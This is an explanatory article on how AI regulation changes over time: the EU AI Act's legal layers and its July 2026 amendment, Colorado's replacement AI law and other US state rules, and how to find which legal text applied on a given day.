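# Keeping AI governance current when the rules change often

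## What kinds of AI rules are there, and how does each kind change?

AI governance, in the legal sense, is the rules that public authorities and standards bodies set for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence, together with the work those organisations do to follow them. The main example here is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), usually called the AI Act, which became law on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk AI systems" such as software that sorts job applications, and sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, before the high-risk duties had applied to anyone. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year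 the Act takes full effect.

An organisation preparing for the Act has to keep up with other rules and guidance as well as the Act itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend some parts of the Act and adopt binding rules that add detail to it. Standards bodies write technical documents that companies use to prove compliance, and the Commission publishes guidance on how it interprets the law. A change to any of these can alter what a company has to do, but they differ in who can change them, how much notice is required and how much legal weight they carry. They are listed below from hardest to easiest to change, at least formally.

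### Statute

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national legislation. Only the European Commission can propose changes to it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then agree on the same text.

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the final version was published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. The amendment took only eight months from proposal to publication. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a reprint of Parliament's press text. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, the Council on 29 June, and the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Lawmakers had a deadline of 2 August, when the high-risk duties would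 otherwise have started.

An amending act of this kind is awkward to read because it consists mostly of instructions, such as "paragraph 3 is replaced by the following". The instructions for the AI Act alone fill 43 numbered items. Anyone who wants the current wording has to merge them into the original or rely on a consolidated text that someone else has prepared.

A rule can enter into force before it applies. The 2026 regulation entered into force on 27 July, the third day after publication, and its changes became part of the AI Act that day. One of them bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, but this ban applies only from 2 December 2026. Anyone who opened the current Act on 1 October 2026 would have found the ban in Article 5, but a company selling a "nudification" app that day was not yet breaching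 it, although criminal law could still apply. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists this as the ninth prohibited practice; the other eight have applied since February 2025.

### Delegated acts

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament and the Council can give the Commission the power to amend or supplement "non-essential" parts of a law. The law itself must grant each such power. The resulting delegated act is as binding as the law, and it often changes the law's wording, usually in an annex. A company that watches only for new votes in Parliament will therefore miss some amendments to the AI Act.

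The table lists the current powers. It builds on *Companion legislation*, an overview by the Austrian communications regulator RTR, and adds two powers that date from July 2026, in Articles 2(13) and 30(2).

| What the Commission may change or specify by delegated act | Article |
| --- | --- |
| Which of the Act's duties to limit for AI in products where sector law already protects people equally well | 2(13) |
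| The conditions under which a system on the high-risk list escapes the high-risk label | 6(6), 6(7) |
| The list of high-risk uses (Annex III) | 7(1), 7(3) |
| The minimum contents of technical documentation (Annex IV) | 11(3) |
| The categories of AI system for which outside assessment bodies receive approval (Annex XIV) | 30(2) |
| The procedures for assessing conformity, and which systems need an outside assessor | 43(5), 43(6) |
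| The contents of the EU declaration of conformity (Annex V) | 47(5) |
| The thresholds and indicators for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 51(3), 52(4) |
| Documentation for general-purpose models, and how to measure what goes into it | 53(5), 53(6) |

The power to change the list of high-risk uses matters most, because the list determines who has the heaviest duties short of a ban. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission may add a use only if it falls within an area that Annex III already covers, such as employment or education, and its risk at least equals that of the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria when judging that risk, including how autonomously the system acts, whether the people affected can opt out, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses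 a significant risk and that removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Adding a new area would take a statute.

All of these powers run through one procedure, Article 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 97* prints with the old and new wording together. It works like this:

1. Parliament and Council grant the powers for five years. The clock started on 1 August 2024 for the original powers and on 27 July 2026 for the two newer ones.
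2. The Commission reports on its use of the powers at least nine months before the five years end. The powers then renew for another five years automatically, unless Parliament or Council opposes this at least three months before the end. For the original powers, that means a report by about 1 November 2028 and any opposition by about 1 May 2029.
3. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts whom each member state has designated.
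4. Once it adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and Council at the same time.
5. Parliament and Council have three months to object, and an objection from either one stops the act. Either can also extend the period by three months. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.
6. Parliament or Council can revoke a power at any time. The revocation takes effect the day after its publication in the Official Journal, or on a later date that it specifies, and delegated acts already in force stay valid.

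At step 5, Parliament and Council can accept or block a delegated act but cannot edit it, so step 3 is the main chance for national governments to influence the wording.

The Commission must adopt its delegated acts on overlapping product rules by 2 August 2027. If it adopts one on the last day, the act cannot enter into force before November 2027 without early clearance, and extending the objection period would push that to February 2028. The high-risk duties for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028, so a manufacturer could have about six months between learning for certain which duties fall away and having to meet the rest. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, advises businesses to reassess their compliance work against sector rules once those acts exist. Delegated acts under the EU's Machinery Regulation have a shorter objection period of two months, extendable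 by two.

Article 7 is in the part of the Act that applies from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, but the five-year term of the power it grants began in August 2024. On a plain reading, two thirds of the first term will have passed before the Commission can change the list, though the Commission might argue that it has had the power since the Act entered into force.

The timings above come from the legal text, not from experience. The Commission had not used any of its delegated powers when RTR wrote its overview, which describes the Act as it stood before the July 2026 amendment.

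### Implementing acts

Member states normally carry out EU law themselves. Where they need uniform conditions for doing so, the Commission can adopt an implementing act under Article 291 of the same treaty. Like a delegated act, it is binding, but it only sets out how to apply the law and does not change the law's text. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use implementing acts to set the rules for regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing new AI systems), for its evaluations of general-purpose models, and for the procedure for fining the providers of those models.

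A committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft of an implementing act. Under the usual "examination procedure", a qualified majority against the draft blocks it. Parliament has no veto, but it can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers. The Commission must then review the draft, though it may keep it. Implementing acts also have no fixed three-month wait, so a company may get less warning of one than of a delegated act.

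Lawmakers can move a subject from this layer to a less binding one. The original Act required the Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, an implementing act with a mandatory template for post-market monitoring plans, which providers use to track how a high-risk system behaves after sale. Since July 2026, the Commission has only had to issue guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

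### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that one of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show that the company does not meet them.

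Following a standard is voluntary, but the choice can affect whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) of the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Common specifications are the Commission's substitute for harmonised standards, and it can adopt them, by implementing act, only where harmonised standards are missing. A gap in the standards can therefore send a company to an outside assessor.

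The standards body revises a standard through its technical committees, and the Commission then references the new edition. The presumption of conformity applies to the referenced edition, which is usually identified by date, so for a while the newest edition on sale may not be the one with legal effect. Companies have generally had to buy these standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest can require free access to them.

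Standards are formally easier to change than the statute because no parliament has to vote on them, but the AI standards have moved more slowly. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for ten sets of deliverables by 30 April 2025, on subjects from risk management to cybersecurity. In July 2026 lawmakers were still citing the "delayed preparation of standards" as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties.

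### Codes of practice

The AI Act also relies on voluntary codes of practice, which companies, experts and other interested parties draw up with the help of the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The AI Office published the code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, in three documents on transparency, copyright and systemic risk. A second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, followed on 10 June 2026. When the Act's transparency duties began to apply that August, the Commission released a first list of more than 180 signatories, according to its announcement, carried in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

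A code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. In a recital to the European Union's 2026 regulation, lawmakers describe codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles.) The Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. If it finds the code adequate, providers of general-purpose models can rely on it to show compliance.

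RTR's overview describes a stronger version, in which the Commission could make a code binding across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. That was correct when written but has been out of date since 27 July 2026. If the Commission finds the labelling code inadequate, it can still impose common rules by implementing act.

The Act requires no objection period or committee vote to revise a code. In practice, the main limit on revisions is whether signatories are willing to stay signed up.

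### Guidance

Guidance is the easiest layer to change. The Commission can issue, rewrite or withdraw its guidelines on its own authority, though it must involve the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and consider the needs of smaller companies. It published guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply, and on the definition of an AI system on 6 February. Guidelines on general-purpose models followed in July 2025 and on transparency in July 2026. National authorities may also publish guidance, so a company working in several countries may have more than one official interpretation to follow.

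None of this binds a court. RTR cites a merger judgment, *Commission v CK Telecoms*, for the principle that the Court of Justice need not follow Commission guidelines when it interprets EU law. But an older ruling, *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), gives non-binding EU texts some weight. A claim against Belgium's occupational diseases fund depended on two Commission recommendations from the 1960s, and a Brussels labour tribunal asked the Court what effect they had. The Court answered that recommendations cannot create rights on which a person can rely before a national court, but that national courts are "bound to take them into consideration", in particular where they help to interpret national measures that implement them or where they supplement binding EU rules. It also said that a court must look at a document's content, not only its label, to see whether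 it was meant to bind.

*Grimaldi* concerned recommendations, a type of act named in the treaty, so its reasoning applies to AI Act guidelines only by analogy. Article 99(1) of the Act gives the guidelines a more direct effect by requiring member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties and in how they enforce them. RTR adds that guidelines often commit the Commission to its published interpretation. A company that follows the guidelines therefore has a good argument before a regulator, but a court may still rule against it. If the Commission revises the guidelines, the company's legal duty stays the same, but its risk of a fine may change.

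### The same problem in the United States

US federal law has a similar hierarchy with fewer levels. Congress passes statutes, and agencies then adopt regulations, which have the force of law, through the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment procedure. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from the public, responds to the significant ones, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The public has a right to be heard but the agency makes the decision, whereas Article 97 gives Parliament and the Council a veto.

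Interpretive rules rank below regulations and tell the public how an agency reads the law. Agencies may issue them without notice and comment. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered whether agencies may also reverse them that way. The case did not involve AI, but the procedure is common to federal agencies generally.

The dispute was about overtime pay for mortgage-loan officers. In 1999 and 2001 the Labor Department wrote letters saying that these employees were entitled to it. The department issued new regulations in 2004, and in 2006, at the request of a mortgage industry association, it advised that the new regulations made the officers exempt from overtime pay. In 2010 it withdrew that advice and returned to its first view, again without notice or comment. The text of the 2004 regulation stayed the same between 2006 and 2010, so an employer tracking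 only that text would have missed the reversal.

The association argued that an agency that reverses its settled interpretation of a regulation has in effect amended the regulation, and must use the procedure for amendments. A federal appeals court had taken that view since 1997, but the Supreme Court rejected it. The Court reasoned that an agency must use the same procedure to change a rule as it used to issue it. Since an interpretive rule can be issued without notice and comment, it can also be changed without them. The Court left it to Congress or the agencies to decide whether a stricter requirement would be good policy.

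All nine justices agreed on the result, but three concurring opinions shared the lower court's worry about agency self-dealing, according to *Administrative Law Leading Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review. At the time, courts generally deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations, so an agency could write a vague regulation with public input and fill in the meaning later without it. The Supreme Court narrowed that deference in 2019.

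The majority noted that a court can still strike down an arbitrary change of position, and that Congress can write safe harbours for people who relied on an agency's earlier advice. The overtime statute already has one. To use it, an employer must be able to show which interpretation was current when it decided what to pay.

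## How much have AI rules changed since 2024, and why?

Since 2024, legislatures have rewritten AI statutes themselves, the kind of rule that is formally hardest to change. In the overtime dispute, by contrast, the Labor Department changed only its interpretation of a regulation, not the text. The two main AI cases are the EU's AI Act and Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, both from 2024. Lawmakers changed both before the main duties had applied to any company. The EU postponed the duties and trimmed some of them, while Colorado repealed its law and wrote a narrower one.

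### How the EU came to amend the AI Act

The 2024 Act set staggered deadlines. The first bans applied from 2 February 2025, as did a duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough to use it sensibly, which the Act calls "AI literacy". Duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Most of the rest was due on 2 August 2026, including the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and scoring borrowers. Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, had until 2 August 2027.

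Companies were supposed to have technical standards well before then. The Commission had given CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver them, which would have left companies about fifteen months to put them into practice. The two bodies missed that deadline. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

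The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which the Act required it to publish by 2 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that officials wanted more time to work through feedback, and that several member states had yet to name the bodies that would enforce the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a note on the draft guidelines, is dated 17 June, less than seven weeks before the high-risk duties were due to start.

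By then the amendment was nearly finished. The Commission had proposed it the previous November as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to several EU digital laws. The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

For eight months, companies had to plan around two timetables. The law in force set a deadline of 2 August 2026, and the proposed timetable would apply only if Parliament and the Council adopted it in time. A company that stopped work in November 2025 would have faced the high-risk duties unprepared if the votes had slipped by a few weeks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before the deadline.

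The dates in this short history are easy to get wrong. The European Parliament Research timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the Official Journal shows that neither institution had voted by then.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

**Postponed.** The table gives the main changes of date.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
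| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state, or shared between several | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Lawmakers also reworded the grace period for high-risk systems already on the market.

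Much of the Act went ahead as planned. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, along with new transparency rules (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Banks welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules, which cover credit scoring (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026), but from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

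Parliament and the Council added two new points to Article 5 that ban "nudification" systems and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed this ban.

A company that supplies an AI system (the provider) breaches the ban if it sells one intended to produce such material. It also does so if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. The recitals mention data cleaning, training a model to refuse, and filtering its output. A user breaches the ban only by using a system to make such material on purpose. A general image generator with working safeguards therefore stays legal, and a user who gets a prohibited image by accident has not broken this rule. For intimate images, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people.

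Lawmakers also gave the AI Office sole charge of some systems that national authorities would otherwise supervise. These include systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and some systems that banks provide. The AI Office can inspect premises and impose fines, and it can charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a company to cooperate. Companies that provide the affected systems now need to follow a different authority's guidance.

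Another change lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The 2024 text allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The new text also allows it, with the same safeguards, for organisations that use those systems and for providers and users of other AI. Lawmakers moved the rule from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, so any compliance document that cites Article 10(5) now needs correcting.

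**Narrowed.** AI that is part of a regulated product counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component" and the product needs an outside assessment. The amendment limits both conditions:

- AI used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as user assistance, convenience or quality control is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that only shortens waiting times for a lift would probably fall outside the category.
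- A product no longer meets the outside-assessment condition if it needs the assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Smaller companies, now including "small mid-caps" that exceed the usual size limits, get simpler documentation and lower caps on fines. Providers that conclude an Annex III system is not high-risk must still register it but can submit less information.

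Companies were already carrying out their AI literacy duty when it changed. Since February 2025, they had been required to take measures to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission proposed moving this responsibility to itself and the member states, but Parliament and the Council kept a weaker duty on companies. Companies must now "take measures to support" staff literacy and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

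The Commission lost three powers to adopt implementing acts, two for approving codes of practice and one for setting the mandatory monitoring template. The recital that explains this does not mention the fallback power over labelling rules, which remains in Article 50(7).

Amending the Act also created more documents for companies to follow. The deadlines in 2027 are:

| Date | What is due |
| --- | --- |
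| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the Act's requirements with EU product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts limiting duties where product law already gives equivalent protection |
| 2 August 2027 | National regulatory sandboxes in operation |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and a voluntary template for post-market monitoring plans |

The monitoring template may therefore arrive only three months before the Annex III duties start. The Commission must also produce several items that have no fixed deadline, including a simplified documentation form and guidelines on simpler quality management for smaller companies. It must also ask the standards bodies for documents to help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

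### Standards and guidelines in late 2026

By October 2026, companies had one harmonised standard for the AI Act. EN 18286:2026 covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs under Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's decision referencing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published on 30 July, described it as the first harmonised standard for the Act, but the standard gave no presumption of conformity until the reference appeared eleven weeks later.

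The standard deals with how a provider runs its organisation. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the AI system itself, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Standards for these requirements were still in development in October. Until standards or common specifications cover all of them, some manufacturers cannot assess their own products. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and pointed companies to the code of practice instead.

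The Commission proposed changes to the European standards system in October 2026 to make it faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). On 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the AI standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

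Guidelines have come out faster than standards, except for the guidelines on high-risk categories, for which the Commission released the draft that Arthur Cox described in June. The amendment did not postpone the provision requiring those guidelines, so the Act still contains the February 2026 deadline.

### Colorado replaces its law before it applies

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, was the first in the United States to regulate the use of AI across important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

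Colorado legislators tried and failed to amend the state's AI Act in their regular 2025 session. Governor Jared Polis called a special session that August, partly to consider amendments, but legislators only postponed the law to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law, arguing that parts of it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case. In May the legislature passed a new law, SB 26-189. It replaced the old law on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), 47 days before the old law was due to apply.

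The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the new duties and much of what was removed. The table below compares the two laws. A "developer" makes or sells a system, and a "deployer" uses it to make decisions.

| | SB 24-205 (never applied) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | "High-risk AI systems" | Automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" an important decision |
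| Care to avoid discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No such duty |
| Risk management programme | Required for deployers | Not required |
| Impact assessments | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review where feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
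| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually with 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |

Some of the work firms did to prepare for the old law is still useful. Firms still need a list of the AI tools they use, but they have to check each one against a new definition. They can also reuse their notices, technical documentation and procedures for handling requests for human review, with changes. Risk management programmes and annual impact assessments no longer have a legal purpose under the Colorado AI law. Bias tests may still be useful because people can bring discrimination claims under a separate state law.

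A firm that had done nothing before May 2026 would have avoided the cost of the abandoned work. That gives firms a reason to wait next time, which is a problem for any legislature that wants companies to prepare early.

Outdated information about the old law also kept circulating after it was replaced. On 8 June, more than three weeks after the replacement, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) reported that the first real US deadline for AI enforcement was 22 days away.

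The new law still lacks some detail. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law starts to apply. His department published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that firms would see the final text only shortly before they had to follow it. In its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication and complained that the department had promised only restraint in enforcement. It also asked for an estimate of compliance costs, which the department had not produced. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

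### Four states, one start date

Colorado and three other states have AI rules that start on or around 1 January 2027, so a company operating nationally has to deal with all of them in the same few weeks. The details for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| State | Rule | Who it covers | Main duties |
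| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of decision tools, whatever their size | Notices, explanations, correction of data, human review |
| California | Regulations under the state's consumer privacy act | Businesses above certain size or data thresholds that use decision tools | Notice before use, access to information, opt-out or human appeal |
| New York | RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced AI models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
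| Illinois | SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced AI models | Similar to New York, with independent annual audits from 2028 |

The New York and Illinois laws concern a small number of AI developers. Colorado's and California's rules reach far more organisations, including ordinary employers and lenders. In *A view from DC*, a comparison for the privacy profession, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) found important differences in what the Colorado and California rules cover. Although the rules overlap, a firm may therefore not be able to use one compliance process for both.

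California's rules apply when a tool "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who understands the tool's output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, the tool only has to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect its outcome. Suppose a lender's software scores loan applications, and a trained employee properly reviews every score before deciding. California's rules would not cover the lender, but Colorado's would if the score affected the result.

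California also requires a business to give its detailed notice when or before it collects the personal information it plans to use. In Colorado, a short public notice can be enough at first, and the detailed explanation comes after an adverse decision. People in Colorado can ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data, but not to opinions, predictions or scores. In California, a business must usually let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

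Large AI developers similarly face different state deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. New York allows 72 hours, while a California law in force since January 2026 allows 15 days. Developers will probably have to build their reporting process around the shorter limit.

### Why the rules changed

Missing standards explain the EU's postponement fairly well. Lawmakers blamed late standards and late national authorities, and the timing fits, since the standards bodies missed their first deadline seven months before the Commission proposed a delay. Companies watching those deadlines had an early warning. They have a similar one now, because only one standard was ready in October 2026, about fourteen months before the Annex III duties start. Lawmakers urged the Commission to have the support in place in time "to avoid further delays".

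**Political reversal** contributed to the changes in both the EU and Colorado. New dates would have been enough to deal with the EU's late standards, but lawmakers also narrowed the high-risk category and loosened the literacy duty, citing the burden on businesses. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels mainly bought itself time. That fairly describes the high-risk duties, most of which survived in substance, but it understates the change for machinery makers. Colorado's reversal went much further. The governor had doubts from the start, and legislators had already tried to change the law in 2025.

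Litigation probably added urgency in Colorado, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because attempts to amend the earlier law began before xAI sued. The new law removed many of the provisions that xAI had attacked, and EPIC expected this to make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The suit's effect on enforcement is less clear. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still treated 1 January as the deadline, which is the safer date for firms to plan around.

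**Federal pressure** on states is harder to separate from the other causes. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, and Colorado's was a main target. But Governor Polis may have wanted a weaker law anyway, since he supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that 40 state attorneys general opposed. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 despite the pressure.

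**New harms** led the EU to ban "nudification" systems. Lawmakers cited the spread of these apps since 2024. The ban began to apply a little over four months after the amendment entered into force. It needed a statute because the Commission cannot add a prohibited practice by delegated act. Lawmakers could add it quickly because an amending act was already under negotiation. If a new harm appears when no amendment is under way, the Commission will have to propose one first.

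## How do you establish which text applied on a given day?

The current AI Act is spread over two issues of the EU's Official Journal. The issue of 12 July 2024 contains the Act as lawmakers first passed it, and the issue of 24 July 2026 contains instructions for changing it. To find out what the Act required on 1 August 2026, someone has to make those changes to the 2024 text and then check which provisions had started to apply by that day.

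Most people open a consolidated text, in which an editor has merged the changes into the original. That is usually good enough for reading, but it is risky for a decision that depends on exact wording or on a date. The editor may be behind or may have made a mistake, and a court may not treat the consolidated text as the law.

### How an editor merges an amendment

The Publications Office, which runs the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, consolidates EU law by merging amendments into the original text. For example, item 39 of the EU's 2026 amending regulation replaces Article 111(2) of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start. An editor removes the old paragraph, inserts the new wording from item 39 and tags it with its source.

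According to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation*, the editors strictly follow the amending act and do not alter the content. In practice, they sometimes have to interpret the instructions. In item 4, lawmakers wrote that the definition of "safety component" "is amended as follows" and then gave a whole new definition, instead of using their usual wording, "is replaced by the following". The editor has to infer that the new definition replaces the old one, which is easy in this case. Editors of the US Code had a much harder time interpreting a 1916 banking law, and they got it wrong.

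Each consolidated text also needs a start date. Under EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology*, editors use the amending act's date of application if it has one, and its date of entry into force if not. The 2026 regulation has no date of application of its own, so the consolidated AI Act should start on the day the regulation enters into force, 27 July 2026. That version would include the "nudification" ban more than four months before the ban applies, so readers still have to check the dates of application in Article 113 of the Act.

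Member states carry out directives through national law, and a directive's start date can depend on its wording. If member states must apply the measures "from" a date, the editors use that date. If they must apply them "by" a date "at the latest", the editors use the date of entry into force, which is often much earlier.

A corrigendum, which fixes an error in a published act, has no date of entry into force of its own, so the editors of the consolidated text backdate it to the day the original act appeared. If the Publications Office corrected a word in the AI Act in March 2027, the consolidated text would show the corrected word from July 2024. A company that saved the Act in 2025 would then have different wording for the same day, although its copy would still accurately record what EUR-Lex showed in 2025.

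A single correction can be listed under two dates. Regulation 2017/1347 corrected Regulation 2017/1221, which had amended the older Regulation 692/2008. EUR-Lex dates the change to Regulation 2017/1221 from 27 July 2017, but the resulting change to Regulation 692/2008 from 1 September 2019.

Consolidated texts also leave out the recitals. EU Monitor's *Codification of Legislation*, a guide to the formal re-enactment of EU laws, notes that a consolidated version includes only the "enacting terms", the binding part of the law. Lawmakers explained the new Article 111(2) in a recital to the 2026 regulation, so a reader has to open that amending act to find the explanation.

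### What legal weight the official texts have

In the EU, a consolidated text has no legal effect. The binding version is the one in the Official Journal, and since 1 July 2013 that has meant the electronic edition, with a few exceptions. An archived EUR-Lex page, *Official Journal*, lists three issues, from 2013, 2014 and 2019, whose paper edition has legal value because the Publications Office's IT systems were disrupted.

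EU institutions, companies and citizens use consolidated texts extensively, according to *Consolidation of the European Union legislation and codification* (2016), a note from the Publications Office of the European Union to a Council working group. The Office updates these texts in 23 or 24 languages once an amending act has been published and is due to apply soon.

#### The United Kingdom

The National Archives runs legislation.gov.uk, the official website for UK law. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, its editors aim to add each amendment within three months of the day it comes into force, and usually do so much sooner. Until then, a box at the top of the page lists the outstanding changes. As the help text *Changes applied to text* explains, a separate table marks each change "Yes", "Not yet" or "N/A", where "N/A" means that the editors do not intend to apply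 it.

Editors typically need four to eight weeks to process a new law before its effects appear in the box, and longer for a very large one. A page with no known outstanding changes may therefore lack an amendment that the editors have not yet processed.

Point-in-time texts also lack a list of outstanding changes, which the editors provide only for the latest and prospective versions. A notice on the page for the *Interpretation Act 1978* as it stood on 9 May 2005 says so. If an editor has missed an old amendment, a reader who goes straight to the historical version will see no sign of it.

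One Act can restrict or extend the effect of another without changing its text. Comparing two versions word by word will miss such a change, which the editors record in notes at the foot of the provision. A provision can also have two current versions, for example one for Wales and another for the rest of the UK.

On legislation.gov.uk, a version's start date is the earliest day on which it had effect for any purpose, which may not be the purpose the reader has in mind. A version without a start date is "prospective". According to the editors' notes on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, this means either that the provision has never come into force or that nobody has yet set a date for a change to it.

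The site used to be much further behind. In an article from around 2018, Infolaw quoted Matthew Bell, then head of legislation at the National Archives, as saying that his team had applied over 70,000 amendments in a year, up from 30,000 two years before. The team now keeps all Acts and most secondary legislation made since 2014 up to date, but only some older secondary legislation. A help page for software developers, *Limitations*, still describes the underlying database as out of date, but that description is probably outdated.

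#### The United States

The United States Code arranges federal statutes by subject in 54 titles. Congress has enacted 27 of these, known as positive law titles, as statutes, so their wording is itself the law. Editors at the House of Representatives compile the other titles from separate Acts. Courts accept a compiled title as evidence of the law, but anyone can rebut it by showing that the wording differs in the Statutes at Large, the official record of Acts as Congress passed them.

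The positive law titles make up only about 25% of the Code, according to *Positive Law Codification* (2026), a presentation by the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which maintains the Code. Title 29, on labour, which contains the overtime statute from the dispute over mortgage-loan officers, is still a compilation.

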